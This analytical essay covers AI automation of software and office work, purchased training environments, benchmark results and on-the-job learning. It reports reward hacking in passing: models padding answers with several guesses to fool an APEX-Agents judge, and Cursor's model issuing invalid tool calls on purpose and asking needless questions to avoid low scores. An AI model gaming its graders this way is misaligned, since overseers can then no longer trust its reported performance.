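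METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is better news for the optimists. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check this conclusion properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If it is right, AI can greatly speed up a software-heavy organisation well before it replaces the staff.

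### Is writing code the same as doing the job?

The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much of software engineering it has automated. Erdil and colleagues point out that people already write only a tiny fraction of all machine code, because compilers generate almost all of it from languages that are easier to use. In 2000, web developers had to write a lot of custom code to make a page keep loading as the reader scrolled. By 2025 they needed only a few lines, yet the number of software engineers had grown.

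Employment need not fall even if AI automates coding. Suppose coding takes 40% of an engineer's time and AI does all of it at no cost. The engineer can then complete 1.67 times as many projects (1 ÷ 0.6). A company with 100 engineers and a fixed amount of work would need only 60. If cheaper software led it to take on 67% more projects, it would still need all 100. If coding were 80% of the job, the company would need five times as many projects to keep everyone employed. Time spent checking the AI's code would make these effects smaller.

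Employment and hiring figures aren't enough to determine how much of software engineering AI has automated. Companies may hire fewer engineers because interest rates rise or because they previously hired too many, and they may keep hiring while the work changes completely. The number of engineers a company needs to produce and maintain the same software would be a more informative measure, but it is hard to track because companies rarely build the same software twice.

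The rest of the job is harder to put into an environment. If a shop asks for "a better returns system", the engineer has to learn whether customers can't find the form or the warehouse loses the parcels. A grader written in advance can check one interpretation of the request, but much of the skill is in choosing the interpretation. Erdil and colleagues also mention decisions that seem harmless at the time but are very hard to reverse later. If an attempt ends after a few hours, the model can't learn from those consequences because they haven't appeared yet.

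Maintainability has the same problem, as METR found when project maintainers rejected many changes that had passed the tests. *StaminaBench* (Sobal, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests how an agent does when it has to keep changing code it wrote itself. The agent builds a small web server and then receives 100 successive requests to change it, each combining five changes, such as renaming a field or adding a new kind of record. The agent is not allowed to see the tests, but the written instructions contain everything it needs.

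All seven open-weight models failed early. The best combination of model and harness averaged 6.2 rounds, counting the first version of the server, before failing a test. When the researchers showed the agents which tests had failed and let them try again, some lasted up to 12 times as long. Those models were weaker than the best commercial ones, so the exact numbers are probably out of date. But even an agent that handles each change correctly 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of getting through 100 changes without an error. Feedback helps a great deal, but on a real project the engineer often has to write the tests that catch the errors.

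Engineers also coordinate with other people, and some now coordinate agents too. Johnston and colleagues found that more than 10% of Codex users supervised at least three agents at once at some point each week. Someone has to divide the work among those agents and notice when two of them make incompatible changes. Models may learn to do this as well, but for now managing agents takes up some of the time that engineers save on typing.

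Responsibility may be the last part of the job to be automated, because it depends on more than a model's ability. If a faulty update stops a bank's payments, customers and regulators will expect an explanation from a person who had the authority to prevent it. OpenAI has strong reasons to automate its own work, yet it writes that its people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system. A company could formally give such decisions to a model, but it would have to trust the model more than the model's record on unclear tasks currently justifies.

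These parts of the job explain Mechanize's apparently contradictory forecast that software engineering may be among both the first and the last white-collar jobs to be automated. Coding is easy to automate early, but Erdil and colleagues consider the job fully automated only when technology companies no longer need anyone with software expertise. As AI takes over coding, engineers could move into product management or planning, where their knowledge is still useful. Companies would need them until AI could do almost everything a person can do at a computer, and by then it would already have taken over much other office work.

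The forecast is reasonable, but its definition of full automation is very strict. If a company went from 1,000 engineers to 50, Erdil and colleagues would not yet call the occupation fully automated. Many engineers could therefore lose their jobs quickly even if full automation takes a long time.

### Did purchased environments cause the progress?

Reinforcement learning clearly helped, and it needs environments. It is much harder to say how much of the progress came from purchased environments, because laboratories also generate tasks automatically and build them in-house. A customer can't tell from a finished model which tasks produced which skills.

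METR's measurements allow a rough comparison with the period before laboratories bought environments on this scale. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimates that the time horizon doubled about every 210 days historically, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. Progress sped up as laboratories scaled up reinforcement learning, but Greenblatt saw no very large jump, though much faster progress had seemed possible.

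If the horizon had kept growing at its historical pace after GPT-5, it would have reached about eight hours some 13 months later, around the time of GPT-6 Astra. The reported figure was about 40 hours, five times as long. The fivefold difference reflects every new cause of progress, including larger and better pre-trained models, more computing power and help from AI in the research itself. But the old pace might have slowed without reinforcement learning, in which case environments account for more than the difference. Kourabi and Patel's claim that OpenAI made its gains over 18 months on a single pre-trained base would support this possibility, if correct.

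Other improvements require no new tasks. In *StaminaBench*, the same model lasted up to six times as long in its best harness as in its worst. The *MirrorCode* budgets suggest that longer attempts help too. A laboratory with many users may also be able to get training material from them that no supplier could sell it. Millions of coding sessions contain requests, corrections and code that people kept or threw away, and DeepSeek already turns its employees' difficult sessions into training tasks.

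The purchases are modest evidence that suppliers contribute something. Laboratories keep paying for difficult coding tasks even though they can generate simple ones for pennies, and Google hired much of Mechanize's team. But buyers can be wrong, and in such a competitive market a small improvement could justify the price. At most, the public evidence shows that graded practice was one important cause of better coding, and that purchased environments supplied an unknown share of it.

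### Would other occupations follow the same path?

Few occupations have anything like a programmer's test suite. A nurse manager, for example, can't run a program to check whether staffing decisions are correct. *METR time horizons* warns that the faster trend since 2024 may partly reflect METR's choice of tasks, because laboratories have concentrated on coding.

Even fields with reliable graders don't advance at the same pace. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but scored 164 on the software index, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. The gaps are small, but they suggest that the best model at one kind of checkable work isn't automatically the best at another.

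Coding ability can still help to automate other jobs directly. An accountant's agent can write a short program to match thousands of invoices with payments, which turns part of the accountant's work into software. Tools built for engineers are also spreading to other professions. Johnston and colleagues found that Codex use was growing fastest outside its original audience of developers. The median OpenAI employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, though much of this may have been for drafting rather than coding.

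METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but the horizons start from very different levels, and it expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. A field whose horizon is a hundredth as long as software's would reach software's present level in about two years if the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, and in almost four years if it doubled every seven months. Both estimates assume that the field has tasks with a clear measure of success, a condition that software meets best.

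## How much other office work can these models do?

By late 2026, AI models could do many well-defined office tasks about as well as a professional. But no published test shows a model doing a whole office job, and most companies in McKinsey's 2026 survey report that AI has had no effect on their operating profit.

### What do the main tests measure?

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) has 1,320 tasks from 44 mainly digital occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a quote for a customer from a price list. Professionals then compare the model's version with a human expert's without knowing which is which.

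*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on 240 complete freelance projects, collected mostly through Upwork. Each comes with the brief and the work that the freelancer delivered. One project is to redesign an engagement ring around a different stone and supply a 3D model and realistic pictures. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version.

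*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), from Mercor, covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Teams of professionals acted out 33 projects for five to ten days each, producing realistic emails, spreadsheets and slides. The AI model then gets tasks set in this material. In one of the shortest, it has to calculate a company's price-earnings ratio from the share price in a valuation model and the earnings in the annual accounts.

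| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical output | Document or spreadsheet | Design, video, audio or 3D model | Short written answer |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours | about 2 hours |
| Information supplied | Only what the task needs | Only what the task needs | About 166 files per project, many of them irrelevant |
| What counts as success | An expert prefers the model's work or calls it a tie | A client would accept it | It meets every point in a scoring guide |
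| Best score at launch | 47.6% (October 2025) | 2.5% (October 2025) | 24% (January 2026) |
| Latest score | 74% (February 2026) | 15.8% (mid-2026) | 82.4% (October 2026, revised test) |

*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), which compares the three tests, reports the 74% for GPT-5.2 Pro. Newer models have probably scored higher. The 15.8% is for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Import AI (2026) reported 16.1% in July, but according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, that figure covered only 218 projects because the US government restricted access to the model before the evaluators had finished.

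The 82.4% score, for Gemini 4 Argon, is from Mercor's *APEX newsletter*. Part of the rise on this test comes from changes to the test. In *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*, Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) cut the 480 tasks to 240 and added missing information, which raised scores overall. Mercor had also published the original tasks with their answers, and its *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* advertises more than 50,000 other tasks for sale, so some models may have been trained on very similar tasks.

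### Why do the scores differ so much?

The Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on freelance projects that had taken people longer, which suggests that the length of the work doesn't explain their failures. Models took minutes to finish some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, yet they couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. The index contains a lot of visual and audio work because evaluators had to be able to inspect the results in a web browser. Models are weaker at such work than at text.

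A whole project also has more ways to fail than a single document. In the first round of tests, evaluators found 36% of the AI's deliverables incomplete and 18% corrupted. The parts of a project also have to be consistent. For an architecture project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen.

The models also have trouble finding information. Patwardhan and colleagues shortened GDPval's instructions to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find a figure, and GPT-5 did worse. In the revised APEX-Agents, a firm's preferred method of calculation may appear only in an old email. Bennett and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 searched the messages in only about 15% of attempts, although they were told that useful information might be there. They did considerably better when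 they searched. More environments could plausibly fix this weakness, since a grader can easily give higher scores to attempts that find the email.

GDPval and APEX-Agents also have different standards. When GPT-5 lost to the human expert on GDPval, other experts most often rated its work acceptable but weaker, so an employer could use some of the work that counts as a loss. These raters judged about 29% of the losses bad or catastrophic. APEX-Agents is stricter about completeness. Even the most consistent model on it, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded on all four of its attempts at only 56.3% of the tasks.

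Test designers can also choose how hard to make the work. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists a best score of 61.8% in accounting. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, November 2026) reported that the best model scored only 12% on difficult tasks from 11 valuable fields, including law, finance and chip design. None of these percentages estimates the share of office work that models can do.

Progress seems to be broad. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers of how well AI performed on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. They found steady improvement across many kinds of work and little sign of sudden jumps in a few of them. If models learned each occupation only from environments built for it, we would expect more jumps, so this is weak evidence for the generalization argument. But better pre-training could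 produce the same pattern, and the study included only tasks that a language model could plausibly help with.

### What does an environment for an expense report contain?

Filing expenses is a typical task in environments for company workflows. Suppose an employee returns from Munich and asks the model to claim the costs of the trip. The environment might contain:

- a mailbox with a taxi receipt for €35, a restaurant bill for €150, and a hotel bill for €412 that the hotel has sent twice
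- a calendar entry naming the two clients who came to dinner
- a travel policy that excludes minibar charges and allows €60 a head for meals with clients
- a copy of the company's expense program, with other employees' claims already in it

The model has to identify the €12 minibar charge on the hotel bill, claim the bill only once, and name the dinner guests. The dinner is within the limit of €180 for three people. The correct total is €400 + €35 + €150 = €585. Claiming the hotel twice would make it €985.

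After the attempt, the grader reads the expense program's database. It checks the three amounts, the guests' names, the attached receipts and the manager who received the claim, and confirms that nobody else's claim has changed. Barber and Denain describe several ways for the model to operate such programs, from calling functions directly to looking at screenshots and clicking. Some old business software can be operated only through the screen, so the model has to learn to use it as a person would.

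Models have become good at this sort of work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists updating customer records among the model's uses. It also reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, taking roughly 40 minutes per task.

A small change makes the expense report much harder to grade. If the dinner had cost €200, the employee could pay the extra €20, claim it with an explanation, or ask the manager first. The best choice depends on the manager, the client and how often this has happened before. Someone writing a grader in advance has to pick one answer or accept all three.

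### Which parts of office work are hard to grade?

For work without a single right answer, the judging model usually applies a scoring guide, or rubric, written by experts. The rubrics in APEX-Agents have about four yes-or-no points per task. Vidgen and colleagues compared their judge's decisions with human labels on 747 such points, and the two matched 98.5% of the time.

The guide may still miss what makes work good. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed guides for freelance projects and found that a design could satisfy every point and still look unprofessional, so they asked evaluators for an overall judgement instead.

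Models can also exploit a guide. In July 2026, Mercor found that models were raising their APEX-Agents scores by giving several answers to questions that had only one correct answer. The judge checked whether the right answer was present, so extra wrong answers did not lower the score. Bennett and colleagues call this "scattergunning". Their new judge gives such answers zero, which cut some older models' scores by more than 20%, even though the instructions had warned them.

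The new judge wrongly rejects 8% of correct points, up from 5.3%. If a task requires four points and the errors are independent, the judge would reject a perfect answer 28% of the time (1 − 0.92⁴). Gemini 4 Argon's score of 82.4% suggests that errors are rarer than this in practice or cluster in a few tasks. In training, a builder can reduce the effect of these errors by giving partial credit for each point.

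Models are worse at judging visual projects. The Center for AI Safety adjusted an automated judge until it matched people's decisions on older models, then applied it to newer ones. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. It ranked the models in nearly the right order, but it could not operate design software well enough to inspect the files properly. A model trained with such a judge could learn to produce fakes like the bathroom picture.

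Human judgement is also an uncertain standard. On GDPval, two experts agreed on only 71% of comparisons, and OpenAI's automated grader agreed with experts on 66%. Agreement on the Remote Labor Index was above 94%, probably because most of the AI's early work was obviously bad. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the work improves.

Tact is difficult for similar reasons. If a supplier has to tell a longtime customer that its discount is ending, a scoring guide can cover whether the letter gives the date and the new price, but not whether the customer will feel insulted and leave. A simulated customer could react to the letter, but the model would then learn what pleases the simulated customer, which may differ from what pleases a real one.

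The results of some office work appear only after months. Mazeika and colleagues left out work such as improving a website's position in search results because evaluators would have had to wait for the outcome. Builders could instead use old decisions with known results, such as loans that customers did or didn't repay. But a bank never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so builders can't use its records to grade a model's decision to approve those applicants.

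### Why have companies seen so little effect?

Use of AI is common but often light. A quarter of US businesses use AI, as do over 60% of computing and publishing firms, according to Census Bureau figures cited in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that in the third quarter, 53% of US employees used AI for work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit, a share no higher than before.

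People who already use AI at work are using stronger models more. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) describes an OpenAI study in which weekly requests to frontier reasoning models per active business user grew 3.5-fold between April and November. Use tended to grow faster in departments where GPT-5.6 had improved more on GDPval, but the correlation was only 0.34 across 19 departments, which could easily be chance.

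Patel thinks this is because the models lack important abilities. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he calls talk of slow adoption "cope for missing capabilities". He cites the researcher Steven Byrnes's point that skilled immigrants fit into a new economy quickly. A human-level model could also read all of a company's messages in minutes, and employers could copy one that had already worked well instead of taking a risk with each new hire.

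Patwardhan and colleagues take the opposite view. They note that electricity, aeroplanes and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, because rules, habits and procedures had to change. On this view, today's business figures are weak evidence of what today's models can do. Johnston and colleagues provide some support, since other organisations use Codex less and more unevenly than OpenAI does, although both have access to the same tool. However, OpenAI's employees do an unusual amount of programming and have good reason to be enthusiastic.

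Freelance work is a useful test of whether slow adoption is the only obstacle to automation, because a client who buys a finished video doesn't have to reorganise anything. The best model failed on 84% of these projects, which suggests that limited ability is also an obstacle. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found shifting demand for freelance services and larger budgets for AI-related projects.

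The cost of checking also limits the benefit. Patwardhan and colleagues consider a professional who has a model try a task, reviews the result and redoes it if it isn't good enough:

expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − share of work accepted) × time to do the task oneself

On average, the tasks took professionals 404 minutes, and reviewing a model's work took 109. GPT-5 needed about 5 minutes per task and beat the expert 39% of the time. If a professional reviewed all of GPT-5's work and redid the other 61% of tasks, the average time would be about 360 minutes, a saving of 11%. If the professional could accept 74% of a model's work, the average would fall to about 219 minutes, a saving of 46%.

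Even that applies to only part of a job. Vidgen and colleagues surveyed 227 bankers, consultants and lawyers, who spent 47% of their time on core work and the rest on tasks such as meetings, messages and administration. If all their core work resembled GDPval's tasks, saving 46% of the time spent on it would free about 22% of the working week. A company that achieved this would save a lot of money, but it would still need most of its staff.

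Patel is therefore probably right that missing abilities, including the local knowledge that people pick up at work, explain why models haven't replaced office workers. Slow adoption better explains why so many companies report no benefit. Missing abilities may soon matter less, because the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose sixfold in less than a year.

### Which jobs lie outside these environments?

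Software environments can't prepare a model for most of the work of electricians, cooks, cleaners or care workers. A model could learn to schedule an electrician's visits or write the invoices, but somebody would still have to do the wiring. Patel notes that robot developers have to go into a thousand different homes to teach machines to pick up dishes or fold laundry.

Some computer work is also hard to simulate because it mostly involves dealing with people. The Remote Labor Index leaves out tutoring and project management for this reason. Simulated students and colleagues can give models some practice, but tutoring has to be judged by whether a real child understands fractions a month later.

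## Would learning on the job make pre-built environments unnecessary?

Learning on the job could replace environments built for a single workplace, but it is less likely to replace those that teach common skills. In 2026, developers were combining the two methods. They trained models in environments until the models were good enough to use, then improved them with notes, longer sessions and users' reactions.

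Continual learning means lasting improvement from experience after deployment. A new account manager gets better over the first six months by noticing what works, without anyone building a training process. If models could do the same, laboratories would have much less reason to buy environments for them to practice in beforehand.

### Are there only two possibilities?

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argues that either models will soon learn on the job in a self-directed way, which makes it pointless to build skills into them beforehand, or they won't, which means artificial general intelligence (AGI) is not imminent. By AGI, Patel means something like a system that can completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs.

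Models can learn on the job to different degrees, and Patel expects this ability to improve gradually. The two branches, in which a model either can or can't learn on the job, therefore don't cover every case. There could be years in which models learn some things at work and still need to practise others first.

The conclusions don't follow automatically either. Even if models can learn on the job in three years, an environment that pays for itself within weeks is still worth buying today. Practice in environments may also give models the ability to learn at work. If models never learn anything permanently on the job, they could still do a lot of work by reading a company's documents at the start of each session. A system that automated half of all knowledge work would be broad job automation, even though it would fall well short of AGI as Patel defines it.

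The dilemma works best against the narrower view that AI will learn like a person within a year or two. Anyone who holds that view has to explain why AI labs are paying for simulated spreadsheets.

### What are the replies?

One explanation is that even if a model could learn a common program at work, learning it separately in every company would waste money. Suppose a model could learn an accounting program by reading 200,000 tokens of instructions and examples at the start of each session. At $3 per million tokens, that would cost $0.60 per session. An environment with 500 tasks at $1,000 each, including computing power, would cost $500,000, as much as about 830,000 sessions. A popular program might reach that number in a day, but a program used by one small company probably never would.

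Patel accepts this reply for common tools. But he objects that most jobs also depend on skills specific to a company, such as the biologists' macrophage sorting, and that models have no reliable and efficient way to pick these up. That is a reason to think environments for common tools aren't enough, but it doesn't imply that they are pointless.

Another reply is that environments only have to produce an automated AI researcher, and that millions of copies of it could then work out how to make models learn from experience. Patel finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people have worked on for most of a century. But inventors don't need to have the abilities they build into machines. AlphaGo, for example, played Go better than the people who built it.

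Patel also points out that automating AI research doesn't require teaching a model to make a consultant's slides, so the laboratories' purchases suggest that they don't expect models to generalize well. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because laboratories also need products to sell, and slides may be one of many tasks they use to add variety.

Mechanize's founders challenge Patel's dilemma most directly. Erdil and colleagues argued in May 2025 that richer and more varied environments would teach models to learn on the job, without a purpose-built environment or grader for each new job. If they are right, building skills in beforehand is not pointless, contrary to the first branch of the dilemma, because it leads to learning on the job.

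In February 2026, Amodei suggested another possibility in Patel's *We are near the end of the exponential*. Broad training, together with what models already learn from reading during a session, might be enough for most of the economic value, even if a model's weights never change after release. Amodei compared this learning within a session to a weaker and shorter-lived form of human learning on the job. In his example, an engineer might need six months to understand a large codebase, whereas a model can just read it.

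Patel replied that code is unusual because it already contains so much of what an engineer needs to know. Few other jobs have such a complete written record, and his video editors spend months learning what he and his audience like. Amodei expected a future model to study the editors' past changes, read viewers' comments and question the staff. Current models don't do this dependably. In Mercor's office tests, they often failed to search the messages.

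### How could a model keep what it learns?

Developers have four main methods, which differ in what remains after the work is done.

| Method | What persists | Main cost | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and memory files | Text that the model can reread | Reading the notes again in later sessions | The notes leave out something important |
| Long context | Everything in the session, until it ends | Computer memory, which grows with every token | The model overlooks or misuses older material |
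| Periodic retraining on user interactions | New weights, shared by all users | Collecting feedback, training and testing | The feedback is noisy or the model games it |
| Weight updates during use | New weights, possibly for one customer | Training and running separate versions | The model forgets old skills or absorbs harmful or private data |

Notes are the simplest method and the easiest to correct, because a company can delete a false or confidential note. But Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, doubts that written notes can convey much skill. He compares them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written advice. He also describes Claude Code undoing an improvement that he and the model had worked hard on, because a summary of the session had left out the reason for it. The saxophone is an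 extreme case, because playing it is a physical skill. A note such as "The finance director must approve invoices over €5,000" probably works well.

A long context keeps the whole session available, so the model doesn't have to rely on summaries. *Prosaic Continual Learning* suggests combining long context with good summaries and detailed documentation, so that a model could function as if it had learned on the job. But long contexts take a lot of memory. Patel calculates in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026) that Llama 3 70B, an older open model, needs about 320 kilobytes per token of context. A million tokens would take 320 gigabytes, more than twice the 140 gigabytes its weights occupy. Newer designs compress this information, but six months of work could still produce a great many tokens.

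Models can also get worse when they work with longer contexts than they trained on, Amodei told Patel. He called this an engineering problem that laboratories can solve by training on longer contexts. That training would require long practice tasks, which is also a reason to buy more environments.

Changing the weights avoids having to reread everything, but one session provides very little data for ordinary training. Patel describes a possible solution called on-policy self-distillation. It uses two copies of a model, one that can see the record of a work session and one that can't:

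1. The copy without the record attempts a task from the job.
2. The copy with the record estimates how likely it would have been to choose each token in that attempt.
3. Training moves the first copy's probabilities towards the second copy's.

In a simple version, the signal for each token is:

signal = ln(probability with the record) − ln(probability without it)

Suppose the model has to route a large invoice. It has a 90% chance of choosing the finance director with the record and a 5% chance without it. If the copy without the record happens to choose the director, the signal is ln(0.90 ÷ 0.05), or about +2.9, so training makes that choice more likely. After enough such training, the model should choose the director without needing the record.

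This method needs no grader, and it gives a signal at every token instead of one score at the end. However, it can only make permanent what the model worked out during the session, including any mistakes. If the attempt goes wrong early, the signals for the remaining steps may be of little use. Patel mentions a proposed fix in which the copy with the record rewrites the attempt from the first error onwards.

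Frequent weight changes bring other dangers. A model may lose old skills as it acquires new ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed, who founded Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning, call it "totally curable" in Sequoia's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, but they have a company to promote. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that if every piece of feedback changed a model, malicious users could easily make it racist. As the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* explains, nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern once it is in the weights.

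Privacy is a particular problem when customers share a model. If a law firm's agent learned about a confidential merger and the provider added that experience to the shared weights, another firm's agent might reveal the merger. Separate weights for each customer would prevent this but cost more to run, because providers save money by processing many customers' requests together. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* adds that companies would need ways to test and undo each update, and predicts that learning on the job will start with common, valuable work where feedback is clear. Ordinary environments also work best for that kind of work.

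### How well do models learn during a long task?

The best evidence on learning within a session comes from *EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a project of the Chinese company ByteDance. *EdgeBench* tests models on 134 tasks in science, software, optimisation, office work, mathematics and games. The tasks take human experts 57 hours on average. A model has at least 12 hours to work on a task, and can run its own checks and submit its work to a separate grader during that time. Depending on the task, the grader returns a score, a list of failed tests or comments like those of a client.

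Averaged over all the tasks, the models' best scores closely followed a curve of this form:

*S*(*t*) = *S*max ÷ (1 + (*t*mid ÷ *t*)^β)

Here *t* is the time spent, *S*max is the maximum score the model approaches, *t*mid is the time it takes to get halfway to that score, and β controls how steep the rise is. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of five models, scored 39.0 after two hours, 45.7 after four and 51.3 after twelve. It gained only 0.4 points in the last two hours. A smooth curve is not necessarily good news, because an employee who stopped improving after a day and a half of work would not be much use.

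A rising best score could also come from luck, since more attempts give a model more chances. Zhu and colleagues tested this on 17 tasks by comparing one continuous 12-hour run of Claude Opus 4.8 with six fresh two-hour runs. The continuous run scored 43.0, while the best of the fresh runs averaged 36.1, so the model benefited from its experience. In a separate test on 42 tasks, increasing the context from 200,000 tokens to a million added 4.4 points after 12 hours, although both versions could keep files and notes.

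Newer models learn faster. On 18 tasks where all the models started with similar scores, GPT-5.5 (April 2026) gained about eight times as much in the first two hours as GPT-5-Codex (September 2025). *EdgeBench* estimates that this learning speed doubles roughly every three months. Laboratories were training on more environments during that period, so the result fits Mechanize's prediction. But the laboratories also improved pre-training and lengthened contexts, and *EdgeBench* can't separate these causes. To isolate the effect of environments, a laboratory could train models that differ only in the number of environments used, then compare how quickly they improve on an unfamiliar task.

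*EdgeBench* measures only part of what Patel means by learning on the job. The models' weights don't change, and nothing carries over from one task to the next. The models also get far more feedback than workers in most offices do. GPT-5.5 made 224 submissions while reconstructing a gravitational-wave signal, and only 27 of them noticeably improved its best score. A manager would not review 224 drafts of a report in 12 hours. A closer test would give a model a month of varied assignments at one company and measure whether it did the last ones better than a fresh copy with the same documents.

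### What have companies released?

Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has published the clearest case of a product that learns from live use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company retrains its Composer model by collecting billions of tokens from sessions, converting users' reactions into scores, updating the weights and testing the new version. The cycle takes about five hours.

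Compared with the existing version, the updated model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. These gains are modest but could add up over many cycles. The feedback is noisy, so each update needs a lot of it.

The model also found ways to game the feedback. Cursor originally discarded any attempt in which the model made an invalid tool request. The model learned to make invalid requests on purpose on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a bad score. Later it began asking users unnecessary questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed both problems by changing how it scored attempts.

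Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use, because real users notice when they don't get what they wanted. This is plausible for code that a programmer checks within an hour, but less so for a contract clause that causes trouble two years later.

Retraining on live use also teaches every user's model the same things. Patel notes that Cursor's autocomplete model, Tab, learns from over 400 million requests a day to do one task, predicting which edits people will accept. A company whose 50 employees each made 100 requests a day would take about 219 years to make as many requests as Tab receives in a day. Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions for particular organisations, but retraining on live use can't yet give a model the local knowledge that Patel considers essential.

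In May 2026, Anthropic released something closer to that, a feature for its hosted agents called "dreaming", which uses notes. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, a scheduled process reviews past sessions, looks for repeated mistakes and shared preferences, and reorganises the agents' memories. A customer can approve the changes first. The AI Track's *Anthropic Introduces Dreaming for Claude Managed Agents* reports that the legal AI company Harvey completed about six times as many tasks. This is weak evidence for dreaming, because the figure comes from a customer at a product launch and Anthropic announced two other features at the same time.

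Patel uses "dreaming" for a much more ambitious idea, in which a model would build a simulation of a customer's workplace, practise there and update its weights. EfficientZero, a game-playing program, did something similar with Atari games. It could probably beat a novice after two hours of real play, because it also played many imagined games. An office is far harder to simulate than an Atari game, and Patel calls the idea speculative.

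### Does Silver's approach do without environments?

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo at Google DeepMind, thinks AI has relied too heavily on human data. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a 2025 essay, he and Sutton argue that agents should learn over long streams of experience instead of short exchanges, and that their rewards should come from the real-world results of their actions rather than from people judging those actions in advance. A health agent, for instance, might learn from changes in a person's resting heart rate instead of from an expert's opinion of its advice.

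Silver has since founded Ineffable Intelligence in London. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April at a $5 billion valuation, the largest first funding round in European history. Two of its investors describe the plan. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* (Huang and Lin) says Silver wants to build a "superlearner" that discovers all its knowledge through experience, with no pre-training. Lightspeed's *Ineffable Intelligence* says the system will learn by interacting with engineering environments.

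Silver's plan rejects human data but would depend on environments even more than current methods do, since a system without pre-training has nothing else to learn from. Those environments would probably have to be very different from the imitation offices that suppliers sell, with room for discoveries that no expert had written into a grader. The funding shows that investors take the idea seriously, but it isn't evidence that the idea works for office jobs. AlphaZero could learn Go without human examples because the rules define every legal move and the winner, whereas office work depends on facts such as a company's refund policy, which a system can't discover by playing against itself.

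Sutton shares this emphasis on experience, but he and Javed argue that an agent has to keep learning in the world itself because the world is far more complex than any simulator. If they are right, even an excellent collection of environments will leave gaps that an agent can fill only by learning on the job.

### Would learning on the job reduce demand?

By 2026, Patel saw training in environments as preparation for learning on the job, no longer as an alternative to it. He argues that this training produces an agent that can find its way around an unfamiliar problem and recover from mistakes, which makes it competent enough to do real work and learn from it. He has given up the claim that building in skills beforehand is pointless, though he still thinks it won't be enough.

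Cursor's case supports this view, since the company still found simulated practice worthwhile when it had a steady supply of real feedback. In March, it described retraining on live use. *Composer 2.5 Upgrade Improves AI Coding Performance And Long-Running Task Execution* (Chowdhry, 2026) reports that in May the company credited its next model partly to more advanced environments.

One reason to keep using pre-built environments is that a model can repeat a simulated task thousands of times from the same starting point. Patel points out that it can't do this with real purchases on Amazon, because Amazon would block the accounts, let alone with court cases or election campaigns. Real work is better for learning what a simulation leaves out, such as how a particular client reacts to bad news. But a model that gets only one attempt at a task has to learn a lot from it, and current training methods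 are poor at that.

The effect on suppliers depends on which kind of learning succeeds. Better notes and longer contexts would probably increase demand for long, varied environments, because models have to practise finding and using information. These improvements would also reduce the need for environments that teach one company's procedures, but few suppliers can sell those profitably anyway.

Retraining on live use is a more direct substitute for purchases, at least for a laboratory with many customers. It can't help where the laboratory's models are still too bad at the work for anyone to use them, so the laboratory would continue to buy environments for new fields. Smaller laboratories would also have to keep buying environments.

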